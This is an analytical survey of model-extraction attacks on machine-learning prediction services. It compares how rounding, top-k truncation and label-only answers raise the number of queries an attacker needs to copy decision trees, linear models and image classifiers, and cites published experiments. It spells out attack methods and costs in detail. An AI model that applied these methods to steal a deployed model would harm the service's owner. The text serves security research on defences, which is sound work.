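Collisions are not the whole explanation. Even without extra rounding, the Steak Survey tree had only 28 identifiers for 193 leaves, yet the top-down attack copied it perfectly. The table compares the six classification trees. Records per leaf is the size of the data set divided by the number of leaves.

| Tree | Classes | Unique identifiers | Records per leaf | Attack weakens at |
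|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Patterns | 51 | 318 of 318 | 602 | 2 decimals |
| Email Importance | 2 | 55 of 109 | 43 | 2 decimals |
| GSS Survey | 3 | 113 of 159 | 321 | 3 or 4 decimals |
| German Credit | 2 | 25 of 26 | 38 | 3 or 4 decimals |
| Email Spam | 2 | 78 of 219 | 21 | 3 or 4 decimals |
| Steak Survey | 5 | 28 of 193 | 2 | 3 or 4 decimals |

The IRS result is easy to understand because the tree has 51 possible labels for 318 leaves, so the label alone often distinguishes one leaf from another. But the Email Importance tree has only two labels and many duplicate identifiers, and rounding to three decimals still did not protect it. Rounding did protect the German Credit tree, which also has two labels and a similar number of records per leaf, even though nearly all of its identifiers are unique.

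The Steak Survey result probably depends on which leaves have the same identifier. Two leaves in distant parts of a tree can share an identifier without hindering the top-down attack, which mainly compares a node with the branches directly below it. Those branches usually differ because the training algorithm chooses splits that separate the classes. The Steak Survey tree has about two records per leaf, so many leaves have identical records and therefore identical scores, but these duplicates apparently hid few important splits.

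This makes the German Credit result harder to explain. A binary tree with 26 leaves has 25 splits, so comparing each node with its two branches, and the branches with each other, takes 75 comparisons. If the scores were spread evenly over a range of 0.5 and all the labels matched, two scores would have a 1 in 500 chance of being equal at three decimals. The expected number of collisions would be 0.15 at three decimals and 0.015 at four, so rounding would usually not disrupt the attack.

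Real scores are less evenly spread. When a split separates a few records from a large group, the larger branch keeps almost the same score as its parent. This could cause many collisions in the GSS tree, which was built from 51,020 records, but it is a less convincing explanation for the German Credit tree, which was built from 1,000. Perhaps the paper's summary of the four trees overstates the effect on the German Credit tree.

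Tramèr and colleagues also built each identifier from only the label and score, and used the "fields" entry just to learn which feature a node tests. If an attacker added this entry to the identifier, two branches that test different features would have different identifiers even if rounding made their scores equal. A collision between two leaves with the same label would not affect the copy's labels. The remaining problem would be branches that test the same feature and have matching labels and scores. Changing the identifier this way should undo much of the protection from rounding, although it needs testing.

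A service could prevent this by refusing incomplete inputs, which Wang and colleagues call an easy countermeasure. With this measure on its own, the attack would have needed 1.5 to 4.3 times as many queries for seven of the eight trees. The measure might work better combined with rounding, because it would leave the attacker with the basic algorithm, which handles collisions less well. Tramèr and colleagues did not report testing this combination. Refusing incomplete inputs would also deny predictions to honest customers with missing data.

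Top-k truncation does not hinder the path-finding attack, because the attack uses only the label and the score of the top class. Truncation could still make rounding more effective. Suppose a three-class tree has two leaves with scores of (0.862, 0.100, 0.038) and (0.862, 0.070, 0.068). An attacker can tell the leaves apart using all three scores, but not using the top score alone.

### Later attacks on trees

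No published study appears to have repeated the rounding experiment on trees. Few researchers have studied how to copy trees. Wang and colleagues cite only three earlier studies, and their own attack disturbs the voltage of the chip that runs the model, which an attacker who can only send queries cannot do. Most of the attack papers surveyed by Oliynyk and colleagues instead describe training a substitute model on the target's answers.

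Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees from labels alone. They expected training a new tree on the answers to work poorly, because tree-building algorithms choose one split at a time without considering the whole tree. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues tried a version of this approach that selects which inputs to send. Their attacker generates random inputs and keeps a current best tree. For each input, the attacker looks for an alternative tree that labels it differently. If the alternative fits the earlier answers almost as well as the current tree, the attacker sends the input to the service. Otherwise the attacker sends the input only with a certain probability.

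| Data set | Queries, path-finding | Queries, labels only | Target's accuracy | Label-only copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| GSS Survey | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79% | 79.3% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Steak Survey | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |

On the two largest data sets, the label-only attack needed about 13 times as many queries as path-finding. An attacker who only wants an accurate model could use the label-only attack regardless of rounding, so rounding could have multiplied that attacker's queries by at most about 13.

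These figures do not measure how often the copy agreed with the target. The Steak Survey copy was 21 percentage points more accurate than its target, so the two agreed on at most 79% of test inputs. An attacker who needs high agreement might have to send many more queries than the table lists.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues list Google and Microsoft as services that returned the exact leaf an input reached in a decision tree. This gives the attacker a unique identifier for every leaf without using the scores, so rounding them makes no difference.

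Attackers can also use explanations instead of scores to copy a tree. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack on services that return counterfactuals. The attacker sends the center of a region and asks for its label and the nearest input in the region with a different label. If the center is (0.5, 0.5) and the nearest such input is (0.5, 0.4), the tree must have a split at 0.4 on the second feature. The attacker divides the region there and repeats the process in both parts until each region has only one label.

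The copy is provably exact, and in experiments the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. It also works on random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees and so have no single leaf to identify. The attack does not use scores, so rounding cannot hinder it. However, the service must always return the nearest counterfactual and let the attacker restrict the search to a chosen region, which is far more access than most attackers can expect.

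## What it costs an attacker when only the label is returned

Rounding and top-k truncation both leave the most probable class in place. An attacker who finds the altered scores useless can ignore them and use an attack that needs only the label. Their copy will then be as good as if the service had never returned scores. Neither countermeasure can therefore force an attacker to make more queries than the best label-only attack needs. If that attack needs ten times as many queries as one that uses exact scores, rounding can multiply the attacker's queries by ten at most.

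Very coarse rounding is a partial exception because it can produce ties. Scores of 0.54 and 0.46 both become 0.5 at one decimal, and the attacker can't tell which class scored higher unless the service also names it. The limit also depends on the best label-only attack, so a multiple measured with a weaker attack overstates what rounding could achieve.

### Locating the boundary of a linear model

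An attacker can find a classifier's decision boundary by collecting labels for many inputs, although each label shows only which side of the boundary an input lies on. Tramèr and colleagues tested one such attack, which Lowd and Meek published in 2005 for linear models with two classes.

The invented logistic model with weights of 1.2 and −0.8 and a constant of 0.3 can serve as an example. It gives (0, 0) a positive label and (−1, 0) a negative one, so the boundary crosses the line between them. Repeated halving, as in the line search on decision trees, leads to (−0.25, 0). A second search between (0, 0) and (0, 1) leads to (0, 0.375). The weighted sum is zero at both points:

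−0.25w₁ + β = 0

0.375w₂ + β = 0

The first weight is therefore 4 times the constant, and the second is −2.67 times the constant. Doubling all three parameters would not change any label, so the attacker cannot learn the size of the constant from labels and can set it to 1. This gives a copy that matches the classifier's labels but not its confidence scores.

With ten halvings per search, the attack takes 23 queries and the copy disagrees with the original on less than 0.1% of inputs. With twenty halvings, it takes 43 queries and the disagreement is about a thousand times smaller. An attacker with exact scores needs three queries. Returning only the label therefore multiplies the number of queries by about 8 or about 14, depending on how exact the copy has to be, so it is hard to give a single figure for any type of model.

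The attack doesn't work on models with more than two classes. It also fails if the service itself converts categories such as occupation into yes-no features, because the attacker then can't change those features gradually.

### Training a copy on labels

Tramèr and colleagues also tried a more general approach, in which the attacker collects labeled inputs and trains a new model on them. They compared three ways of choosing the inputs.

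Uniform retraining trains a copy on random inputs labeled by the target. Line-search retraining instead trains on inputs close to the target's boundary, which it finds with the halving procedure, so unlike the Lowd-Meek attack it does not require a linear model. Adaptive retraining divides the query budget into rounds. In the first round, the attacker queries the target on random inputs and trains a rough copy. In each later round, they query the target on inputs near the copy's own boundary, where the copy is least certain, and retrain.

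On binary logistic models, adaptive retraining was the best of the three and beat even the Lowd-Meek attack at small query budgets. Once the attacker had enough queries to run a line search for every feature, the Lowd-Meek attack was clearly more efficient. Adaptive retraining worked about equally well when the service converted the categories itself.

On softmax models, adaptive retraining again did best, but line searches were no better than random inputs, possibly because the attacker had to divide the searches among several boundaries. On neural networks with one hidden layer, neither method did much better than random inputs.

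The table compares these attacks with equation solving from unrounded scores. Query counts are averages over the data sets, and prices are based on Google's minimum price in 2016.

| Target and label-only attack | Queries with scores | Agreement | Queries with labels | Agreement | Multiple | Price with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary logistic, adaptive retraining | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% | 20 | $0.41 |
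| Binary logistic, Lowd-Meek | 41 | 100% | about 2,050 | not stated | 50 | $1.03 |
| Softmax regression, retraining | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% | 100 | $13.00 |
| Small neural network, retraining | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.16% | 20 | $54.10 |

The paper labels the 99.16% an error rate, but it is evidently an agreement rate, since the paper describes the attack as a partial success. On random inputs the figure was 98.24%.

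### How far to trust these multiples

The multiples are round numbers because Tramèr and colleagues set each query budget as a multiple of the number of parameters. The softmax attack, for example, used 100 label-only queries per parameter. A smaller budget might also have reached 99.9%, which would put the true multiple below 100. But equation solving also needs fewer queries than they used. For the five-class census model, 106 answers are enough, while 100 queries per parameter comes to 53,000, or 500 times as many.

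The multiple of 20 for neural networks is probably too low, because the label-only copies were worse than the copies made with scores. On the census data, the label-only attack used 100 queries per parameter to reach 99.16% agreement. Equation solving, which uses the scores, passed that level somewhere between one and two queries per parameter. If the other networks behaved like this one, an equally good copy took 50 to 100 times as many queries without scores.

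For these models, then, the upper limit on rounding's effect is fairly high, at least in relative terms, but the measured effect on softmax models was well below it. The limit for decision trees is lower, at about 13 on the two largest data sets.

Copying a softmax model from labels alone still costs only $13. Tramèr and colleagues note that the attack may appeal to someone with a lot to gain, such as an intruder trying to evade a detector. They are less sure about neural networks, where the attack might cost more than using the service honestly.

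### The multiple for deep networks

Copying a deep image classifier is a different problem because attackers usually accept much lower agreement between the copy and the original. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measured how losing the scores affects an attack while testing a defence whose stated aim was to make attackers discard them.

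Their defence, called Reverse Sigmoid, replaces each score y with

α(y − β(s(γ s⁻¹(y)) − ½))

Here s is the sigmoid function, β sets the size of the change, γ sets its steepness, and α rescales the scores so that they sum to 1. The formula lowers scores above 0.5 and raises those below it. Over part of the range, two different original scores produce the same returned score, so even an attacker who knows the formula can't simply reverse it.

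The defense was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The attacker had unlabeled images from the same collection and knew the target's architecture. With 19,200 queries to the undefended model, the copy agreed with the target on 82% of test images. Training on the altered scores reduced this to 40%. Three attempts to compensate for the defense lowered agreement further, to between 10% and 22%.

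An attacker who ignored the scores and trained on labels reached 78%, only four percentage points lower than was possible at this budget without the defence. Training on the defended scores gave a worse result than training on labels alone. More rounding could not have lowered the 78% as long as the returned label stayed the same, because this attacker did not use the scores.

An attacker with scores needed 4,800 queries to reach 78% agreement, and one without scores needed four times as many. The query budgets that Lee and colleagues mention are consistent with a series of doublings, so the true multiple could be nearer 2 or nearer 8. Their defence also changed the top label on 15% of CIFAR-10 test images. If the label-only attacker trained on defended answers, some of the extra queries made up for wrong labels rather than missing scores.

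Lee and colleagues report a much larger multiple for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A copy trained with scores reached 97% agreement from 300 images, while one trained on labels reached only 96% from 19,200. They call this a factor of 64, but the two copies differ in quality. The multiple must be more than 64 for 97% agreement, but it could be much smaller for 96%, because the label-only copy may have reached that level long before 19,200 images and then stopped improving.

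The choice of network also mattered. The main tests used a different architecture, and there a copy of an undefended MNIST model reached only 93% after 19,200 queries with full scores, which is worse than the label-only result. The factor of 64 therefore probably reflects one particular pair of small networks more than digit classifiers in general.

A copy that matched the target's labels did not necessarily match its confidence scores. Even with 19,200 queries, the label-only copy on CIFAR-10 produced scores further from the target's than a copy trained with scores did. This doesn't matter to an attacker who wants only a working classifier, but it does to one who wants to sell predictions with reliable probabilities.

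### When the attacker has the wrong images

Returning only labels weakens attacks more when the attacker lacks suitable images. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) examines attackers who send photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, to classifiers trained on other data. It reports that existing attacks performed up to 30.5% worse when the target returned labels instead of scores.

The likely reason is that an unrelated photograph often fits none of the target's classes well. In the paper's example, a bird classifier gave one picture a score of 0.136 for "Anna hummingbird" and 0.117 for "common yellowthroat". When only the label is returned, the attacker sees just "Anna hummingbird", and a copy trained on that label learns nothing about the second bird. An attacker with images of the kind the target was built to classify loses less, because one class usually describes each image well.

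*Black-Box Dissector* uses more queries to recover some of the information missing from the labels. The attacker covers the part of an image on which the copy bases its decision, then sends the image to the classifier again. If the label changes, the attacker learns which other class the image resembles. The attacker also trains the copy on its own averaged predictions for partly covered images, which reduces overfitting to the labels.

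| Target | Target's accuracy | Earlier label-only attack (KnockoffNets) | *Black-Box Dissector*, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 74.4% | 80.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.5% | 84.5% | 91.6% |
| Caltech256 (256 kinds of object) | 78.4% | 55.3% | 63.8% |
| CUBS200 (200 kinds of bird) | 77.1% | 28.0% | 44.4% |

Each label-only copy used 30,000 queries, including the queries for covered images. A defender who had tested label-only protection with KnockoffNets would have expected a bird classifier to be almost impossible to copy with this many queries, but a better attack raised the copy's accuracy by 16 points. The bird copy was still 33 points less accurate than its target. Withholding scores may therefore still give substantial protection to a classifier with many similar classes, at least against an attacker with poorly matched images and a modest query budget.

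### What newer attacks have done to the multiple

These experiments date from 2016 to 2021, and attackers now need fewer queries. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that label the members of a network, such as researchers linked by joint papers. Their attacker gets only labels and is limited to as few as 100 queries.

The attack saves queries by learning almost everything except the labels without querying the target. When the target must label members it has not seen before, the attacker uses a network with random, untrained weights to turn each member and its links into a list of numbers, which works because the pattern of links already carries much of the information. The attacker then groups these lists into 100 clusters, queries the target for the label of the most central member of each, and trains a small classifier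 on the 100 labels.

On the Physics data set, the copy was 91.2% accurate, compared with 96.0% for the target. Podhajski and colleagues contrast this attack with an earlier one that took about 5,000 queries and also used embeddings, the target's internal representations of its inputs, which reveal more than scores do.

That comparison suggests that a label-only attack can now succeed with a fiftieth of the queries needed by an attack that receives much richer answers, but the paper's results table weakens this conclusion. The older attack reached 90.6% when it used the same type of copy and the same 100 queries. In this setting, the new attack was more accurate than both earlier embedding-based attacks on all five data sets, but mostly by small margins. On WikiCS, however, its agreement with the target was 73.6%, against 81.0% for the best embedding-based attack.

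Podhajski and colleagues did not give their attack access to scores, so their experiment doesn't measure how many times more queries an attacker needs with labels alone. But if 100 labels are enough to build a copy within five points of the Physics target's accuracy, rounding that target's scores can't do much to keep this attacker from reaching similar accuracy.

*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), which uses an image generator to produce the queries, still reports better copies with scores than with labels. With scores, its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.8% accuracy from 5,000 queries, while five earlier attacks reached at most 13.4% with as many queries. The method of choosing inputs can evidently matter far more than a fourfold difference in the number of queries.

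The multiple also remains large for an attacker who can solve for the target's parameters exactly, as *HE-OFT* shows for the last layer of a text classifier.

### Recovering a network's weights from labels

Some attackers want a model's weights rather than a copy that behaves similarly. Until recently, nobody had shown that an attacker could recover the weights of a trained deep network from labels alone, without inside access. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, showed this for small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

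The target networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. In such a network, the boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between two inputs with different labels, then follows the boundary to a bend and measures the boundary's direction on both sides. From many bends caused by the same neuron, the attacker can work out that neuron's weights, up to a common factor. The attacker works through the network layer by layer.

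| Target | Hidden layers of 16 neurons | Queries | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

At Google's old minimum price, these attacks would have cost about $2.7 million and $53 million. The smaller networks have about 13,500 parameters, so the attacker sent nearly 400,000 queries per parameter. Ito and colleagues did not attack the same networks using scores, so their results don't show how many times more queries an attacker needs without them. They also measured agreement between the copied and original networks on random noise, not on pictures of digits or clothing.

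The number of queries an attacker needs may grow steeply with network depth. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), found that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. The attacker would normally wait for the neuron to switch off, but this becomes exponentially harder to observe in deeper networks. The paper proposes inferring the missing weights from later layers instead. Even so, an attacker who only wants a working classifier has little reason to make billions of queries when a few thousand labels can train a usable copy.

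## Rounded and truncated scores as training targets for a copied image classifier

A large image classifier has millions of parameters, too many to recover with the equation-solving attack, so attackers usually copy one by training a second network on its answers. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) developed the best-known attack of this kind and measured how rounding and truncation affect it. *Black-Box Dissector* later used this attack as its label-only baseline.

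The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture or training images, or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the target photographs from a large public collection, records the scores, and then takes a network already trained to recognize everyday objects and continues training it on those photographs and scores. This network can already detect shapes and textures, so it mainly has to learn how the target maps them to classes.

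Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is

L = −(y₁ ln q₁ + y₂ ln q₂ + … + y_c ln q_c)

Here y₁ to y_c are the target's scores for the c classes, and q₁ to q_c are the copy's. The loss weights each class by the target's score for it. If the target's scores sum to 1, the loss is lowest when the copy gives the same scores.

An attacker can copy a classifier using photographs that have little to do with its task. Orekondy and colleagues copied four classifiers using 60,000 random photographs from ImageNet. For comparison, they also trained copies on the original classifiers' training photographs.

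| Target | Classes | Classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy from ImageNet photographs | Copy from target's training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 256 | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 200 | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% |
| Indoor67 (rooms and other interiors) | 67 | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| Diabetic5 (stages of an eye disease) | 5 | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 54.3% |

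At the prices they quote for commercial image recognition, $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, 60,000 answers would cost $60 to $120.

### What the copy learns from an altered answer

For one photograph that Orekondy and colleagues sent to the Caltech256 classifier, the top three scores were 0.27 for "tomato", 0.18 for "dice" and 0.01 for "stained glass". The other 253 classes therefore shared about 0.54, and none scored above 0.015. Rounding to one decimal leaves 0.3 for tomato, 0.2 for dice and zero for the other 254 classes.

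The rounded scores, 0.3 for tomato and 0.2 for dice, sum to 0.5. The loss is lowest when the copy's scores equal the returned scores divided by their sum, so the copy learns to give tomato 0.6 and dice 0.4. The target classifier had given more than half of the probability to other classes, but the copy learns to give them zero.

The table shows what the copy would learn from each form of this answer, if the 253 unlisted classes all had the same score of about 0.002.

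| Returned answer | Sum of returned scores | Tomato | Dice | Stained glass | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 2 decimals | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 decimal | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Top 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label only | none returned | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

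The sum of a photograph's returned scores, S, also determines how much the photograph influences training. Each training step raises or lowers the copy's logit for a class in proportion to y − Sq, where y is the returned score for that class and q is the probability the copy assigns to it. A photograph whose scores sum to 0.46 therefore has less than half the influence of one whose scores sum to 1.

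This makes top-1 truncation different from label-only output, even though both train the copy to answer "tomato" with certainty. Training on labels normally gives every photograph the same weight. With top-1 truncation, the tomato photograph gets only 0.27 of that weight, because that was the target's confidence in its answer. This may help the attacker, since a label is a poor summary of the target's output when its confidence is low.

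If every score is below 0.05, rounding to one decimal turns them all into zeros, and the copy learns nothing from the photograph. This can happen only with more than 20 classes, because the highest of c scores is always at least 1/c.

With ten classes, rounding changes even an uncertain prediction fairly little. The invented scores for the badly written 4 were 0.62, 0.21 and 0.07. Rounded to one decimal, they become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which are rescaled to 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11 to train the copy. The classes rounded to zero held 10% of the probability, compared with 55% for the tomato photograph. If a ten-class classifier gives its top class 0.99999, even the exact scores add almost no information beyond the label.

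These calculations assume that the attacker trains on the returned scores as they are. In a simple form of score recovery, an attacker who received only the top two scores for the tomato photograph could approximate the original scores by spreading the missing 0.55 evenly over the other 254 classes.

### The truncation experiment in *Knockoff Nets*

Orekondy and colleagues report results for truncated scores from a target with 256 classes, which matches their Caltech256 classifier. They either kept the top k scores unchanged and set the rest to zero, or rounded every score to r decimals. They also tried returning only the label. They trained the copy on these altered outputs without trying to reconstruct the original scores.

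They report the copy's accuracy as a fraction of "original" performance, which apparently means the accuracy of a copy trained on full scores. The fraction for labels stayed at three quarters at every query budget, and a copy trained on very few photographs could hardly reach three quarters of the target's accuracy. The last column of the table converts the fractions into percentages, assuming that the full-score copy reaches 75.4%, as it did with 60,000 ImageNet photographs. These percentages are estimates, because the discussion of this test does not specify which photographs the attacker sent.

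| Returned answer | Accuracy relative to full-score copy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.76 to 0.84 | 57% to 63% |
| Top 2 | 0.91 | 69% |
| Top 5 | 0.96 | 72% |
| 2 decimals | 0.99 | 75% |

Rounding to two decimals gave this target almost no protection, and keeping only the top five of the 256 scores gave it little more. Adding the second-highest score to the label closed about half of the gap between the copy trained on labels alone and the copy trained on full scores. Adding the next three scores closed roughly half of what remained.

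The result for two decimals is striking because rounding must have turned so many scores into zero. With 256 classes, the average score is about 0.004, which rounds to 0.00. If the tail of the scores for the tomato photograph was spread evenly, rounding removed more than half of the probability in that answer. Either such answers were rare, or the small scores did little to improve the copy's accuracy.

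Label-only output lowered the copy's accuracy more. The label-only copy was 0.76 to 0.84 times as accurate as the full-score copy at every query budget Orekondy and colleagues tried, so sending more photographs did not close the gap. They do not say how many more queries an attacker would need to match the full-score copy using labels alone.

The paper's discussion gives no figure for rounding to one decimal, but its supplement shows the top three scores for nine photographs sent to the Caltech256 classifier. Rounding to one decimal would leave one score above zero for two photographs, two scores for three photographs, and at least three scores for another three. The ninth is borderline because its third score is 0.05. In these examples, rounding deletes about as much as truncation to the top two or three, and it also distorts the scores it keeps, for example by raising 0.07 to 0.1. The copy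 could therefore plausibly lose around 10% of its accuracy, though this is a guess from nine photographs.

The experiment also measured only accuracy on true labels, not how often the copies agreed with the target or whether the copies' scores were reliable. The table for the tomato photograph suggests that the copies would be overconfident, because deleting a score shifts probability toward the remaining classes.

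### Choosing photographs by their scores

The attacker can also use scores to decide which photographs to send next. Orekondy and colleagues tested an adaptive strategy that relies on the category names of the attacker's own photographs. After each answer, the attacker computes a reward and becomes more likely to send photographs from categories that earned high rewards.

One of these rewards is certainty, the difference between the target's top two scores. A large difference suggests that the photograph resembles something the target was trained on. Another reward favors variety in the target's answers, and a third favors photographs for which the copy's answers still differ from the target's.

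Top-2 truncation leaves the certainty reward unchanged, while label-only output removes it. One-decimal rounding keeps the reward but limits it to 11 values.

Losing this reward would matter most to an attacker whose collection includes the target's own training photographs among many others. With such a collection, an attacker using the adaptive strategy needed 10,000 queries to copy the bird classifier to 68.3% accuracy, while one selecting images at random needed 60,000. The strategy usually brought small gains with only ImageNet or a similar public collection, so disrupting it by rounding or truncating scores would do little against the more typical attacker. Orekondy and colleagues did not report whether the truncation test used random or adaptive selection.

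### A second test found larger losses

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack on Caltech256, CUBS200 and Diabetic5, and added two targets, one trained on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, and the other on CIFAR-10. They compared copies trained on full scores with copies trained on labels alone.

| Target | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy from full scores | Copy from labels | Labels relative to full scores |
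|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% | 0.61 |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% | 0.33 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 0.75 |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% | 0.92 |

The loss on Caltech256 was much larger than in the earlier experiment, where the label-only copy kept at least 76% of the full-score copy's accuracy. Atli and colleagues write that top-k truncation and rounding also make the copy worse, but they give no measurements for either. Their table therefore shows only the most accuracy a copy could lose to rounding or truncation, which is 37 percentage points for birds and less than one for traffic signs.

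The full-score accuracies in the same paper's comparison with labels are lower than those in its main experiment, which used 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The copy of the CIFAR-10 target was 88.2% accurate in the main experiment but 71.1% in the comparison, and the copy of the bird classifier was 70.9% accurate in the main experiment but 54.8% in the comparison. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The attacker may have sent fewer photographs in the comparison, in which case sending more might have improved the label-only copies as well.

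Atli and colleagues conclude that withholding scores hurts the copy most when the target has many classes, because a label then conveys a smaller part of the full answer. Caltech256 and CUBS200 fit this explanation, but the other targets do not, since the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points with 10 classes while the traffic sign copy lost 0.8 with 43. Atli and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss on all three smaller targets, including CIFAR-10, as "low or zero".

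Other choices affected the copy's accuracy at least as much as the form of the answer. When the traffic sign target was a five-layer network trained from scratch instead of a pretrained ResNet-34, the copy's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 54.5%, even with full scores. The five-layer target was less accurate, at 91.5%, but this explains only a small part of the drop. Changing the network would have lowered the copy's accuracy far more than withholding every score. When the attacker used photographs of retinas to copy the other classifiers, the copies were only 3.9% to 41.9% accurate.

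### Confidence and the number of classes

The number of classes limits how widely scores can spread, but the actual spread depends on the target classifier and the photograph. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured this spread for three classifiers on the kind of images they were trained to recognize. One of their data sets, Tiny-ImageNet, consists of small versions of ImageNet photographs in 200 classes.

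| Target's data set | Classes | Median top score | Median sum of all other scores | Images with top score under 2.7 times the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | above 0.99999 | 0.0000008 | 2.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 13.4% |

Even rounding to five decimals leaves only the label for the median CIFAR-10 image. On CIFAR-100, the top class was at least 245 times as probable as the second for half the images, so the second-highest score was at most 0.0041. Rounding to two decimals therefore reduces every score except the top one to zero for at least half the images, and copying from those answers hardly differs from copying from labels.

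The Tiny-ImageNet classifier was more confident than the CIFAR-100 classifier, although it had twice as many classes. Ullah and Khojasteh attribute this to its quality, since it was the only one of the three classifiers that started from a pretrained network. They conclude that confidence depends on a classifier's quality, not its number of classes. Three classifiers that also differ in architecture and data are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they do show that having 200 classes does not guarantee spread-out scores.

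These measurements are consistent with *Black-Box Dissector*, in which attackers who sent unrelated photographs made much worse copies without the scores. When the images are of the kind the classifier was trained on, most answers contain little more than a label even before the service rounds or truncates the scores.

The attacker's choice of images could explain the different results for CIFAR-10. In the 2018 test by Lee and colleagues, the attacker had images from CIFAR-10 itself, and switching from scores to labels lowered agreement by four points. In the test by Atli and colleagues, the attacker sent ImageNet photographs, and the same switch lowered accuracy by 17.5 points. The two experiments also used different networks and measures, so the choice of images is only one possible cause.

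Diabetic5 fits the pattern less well. Orekondy and colleagues describe their target as confident on all images, which would explain why labels alone were almost sufficient in the later test. But in one of their printed examples, the top three scores for a photograph were 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. The traffic sign result is also hard to assess, because Atli and colleagues do not report how confident that target was on ImageNet photographs.

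Differences in confidence may also make laboratory results a poor guide to commercial services. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SECURITYNET*, collected 910 publicly available image classifiers and compared some of them with the targets that security researchers train. CIFAR-100 targets in well-known papers on copying and related attacks averaged 69.0% accuracy, against 78.5% for the public models. If more accurate classifiers are also more confident, experiments on weak targets overstate how much an attacker with suitable images gains from the scores, and therefore how much of that gain rounding could remove.

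### Evidence from knowledge distillation

Engineers also copy models for legitimate reasons. In knowledge distillation, they train a small network, the student, on the scores of a larger one, the teacher, to get a model that needs less computation. They sometimes store only the top few scores for each image to save space. For 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, a full set of scores at two bytes each takes 2.4 gigabytes, while the top ten scores with their class numbers take about 0.05 gigabytes.

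This practice suggests that truncated scores can be good training material, but it is weak evidence about attacks because an attacker lacks two advantages that the engineers have. The engineers usually train the student on the teacher's own training images, on which the teacher tends to be confident. They also have the true labels, which the student can learn from when the stored scores contain little information.

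*Knockoff Nets* allows a comparison between scores and labels on the same images. The four targets were trained on true labels, and one set of copies was trained on the targets' scores for the same photographs. The copy was 3.8 points more accurate than the target on Caltech256, but less accurate by 0.5 points on interiors, 6.2 points on birds and 3.8 points on Diabetic5. On Diabetic5, Orekondy and colleagues had given the target an additional advantage by adjusting its training for rare classes, which they found added about eight points.

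Scores were not consistently better than labels when the network could train on the right photographs. However, these were the true labels, whereas an attacker receives the target's labels, some of which are wrong.

*ADS-C* provides a comparison closer to an attack. Its attacker has unlabeled images from the same source as the target's training data and can train on either the returned scores or the returned labels. Ullah and Khojasteh's defense first trains a small stand-in for the attacker's copy. For each query, it estimates which classes would harm the stand-in most if the stand-in learned to consider them more likely, then raises those classes' scores as far as it can without changing the top class.

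A copy trained on the altered scores was 17.4 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a copy trained on undefended scores. It was 17.1 and 29.7 points less accurate than a copy trained on labels. If both comparisons used the same kind of copy, the one trained on undefended scores would have been 0.3 points more accurate than the one trained on labels on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-10.

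That leaves almost nothing for rounding or truncation to remove. It also seems to conflict with Ullah and Khojasteh's own statement that scores are "markedly more effective" than labels for distillation. They cite an experiment by Furlanello and colleagues, in which destroying the pattern among the lower scores removed most of the benefit of distillation. Both can be true if the benefit is already small when the target is confident and suitable images are plentiful.

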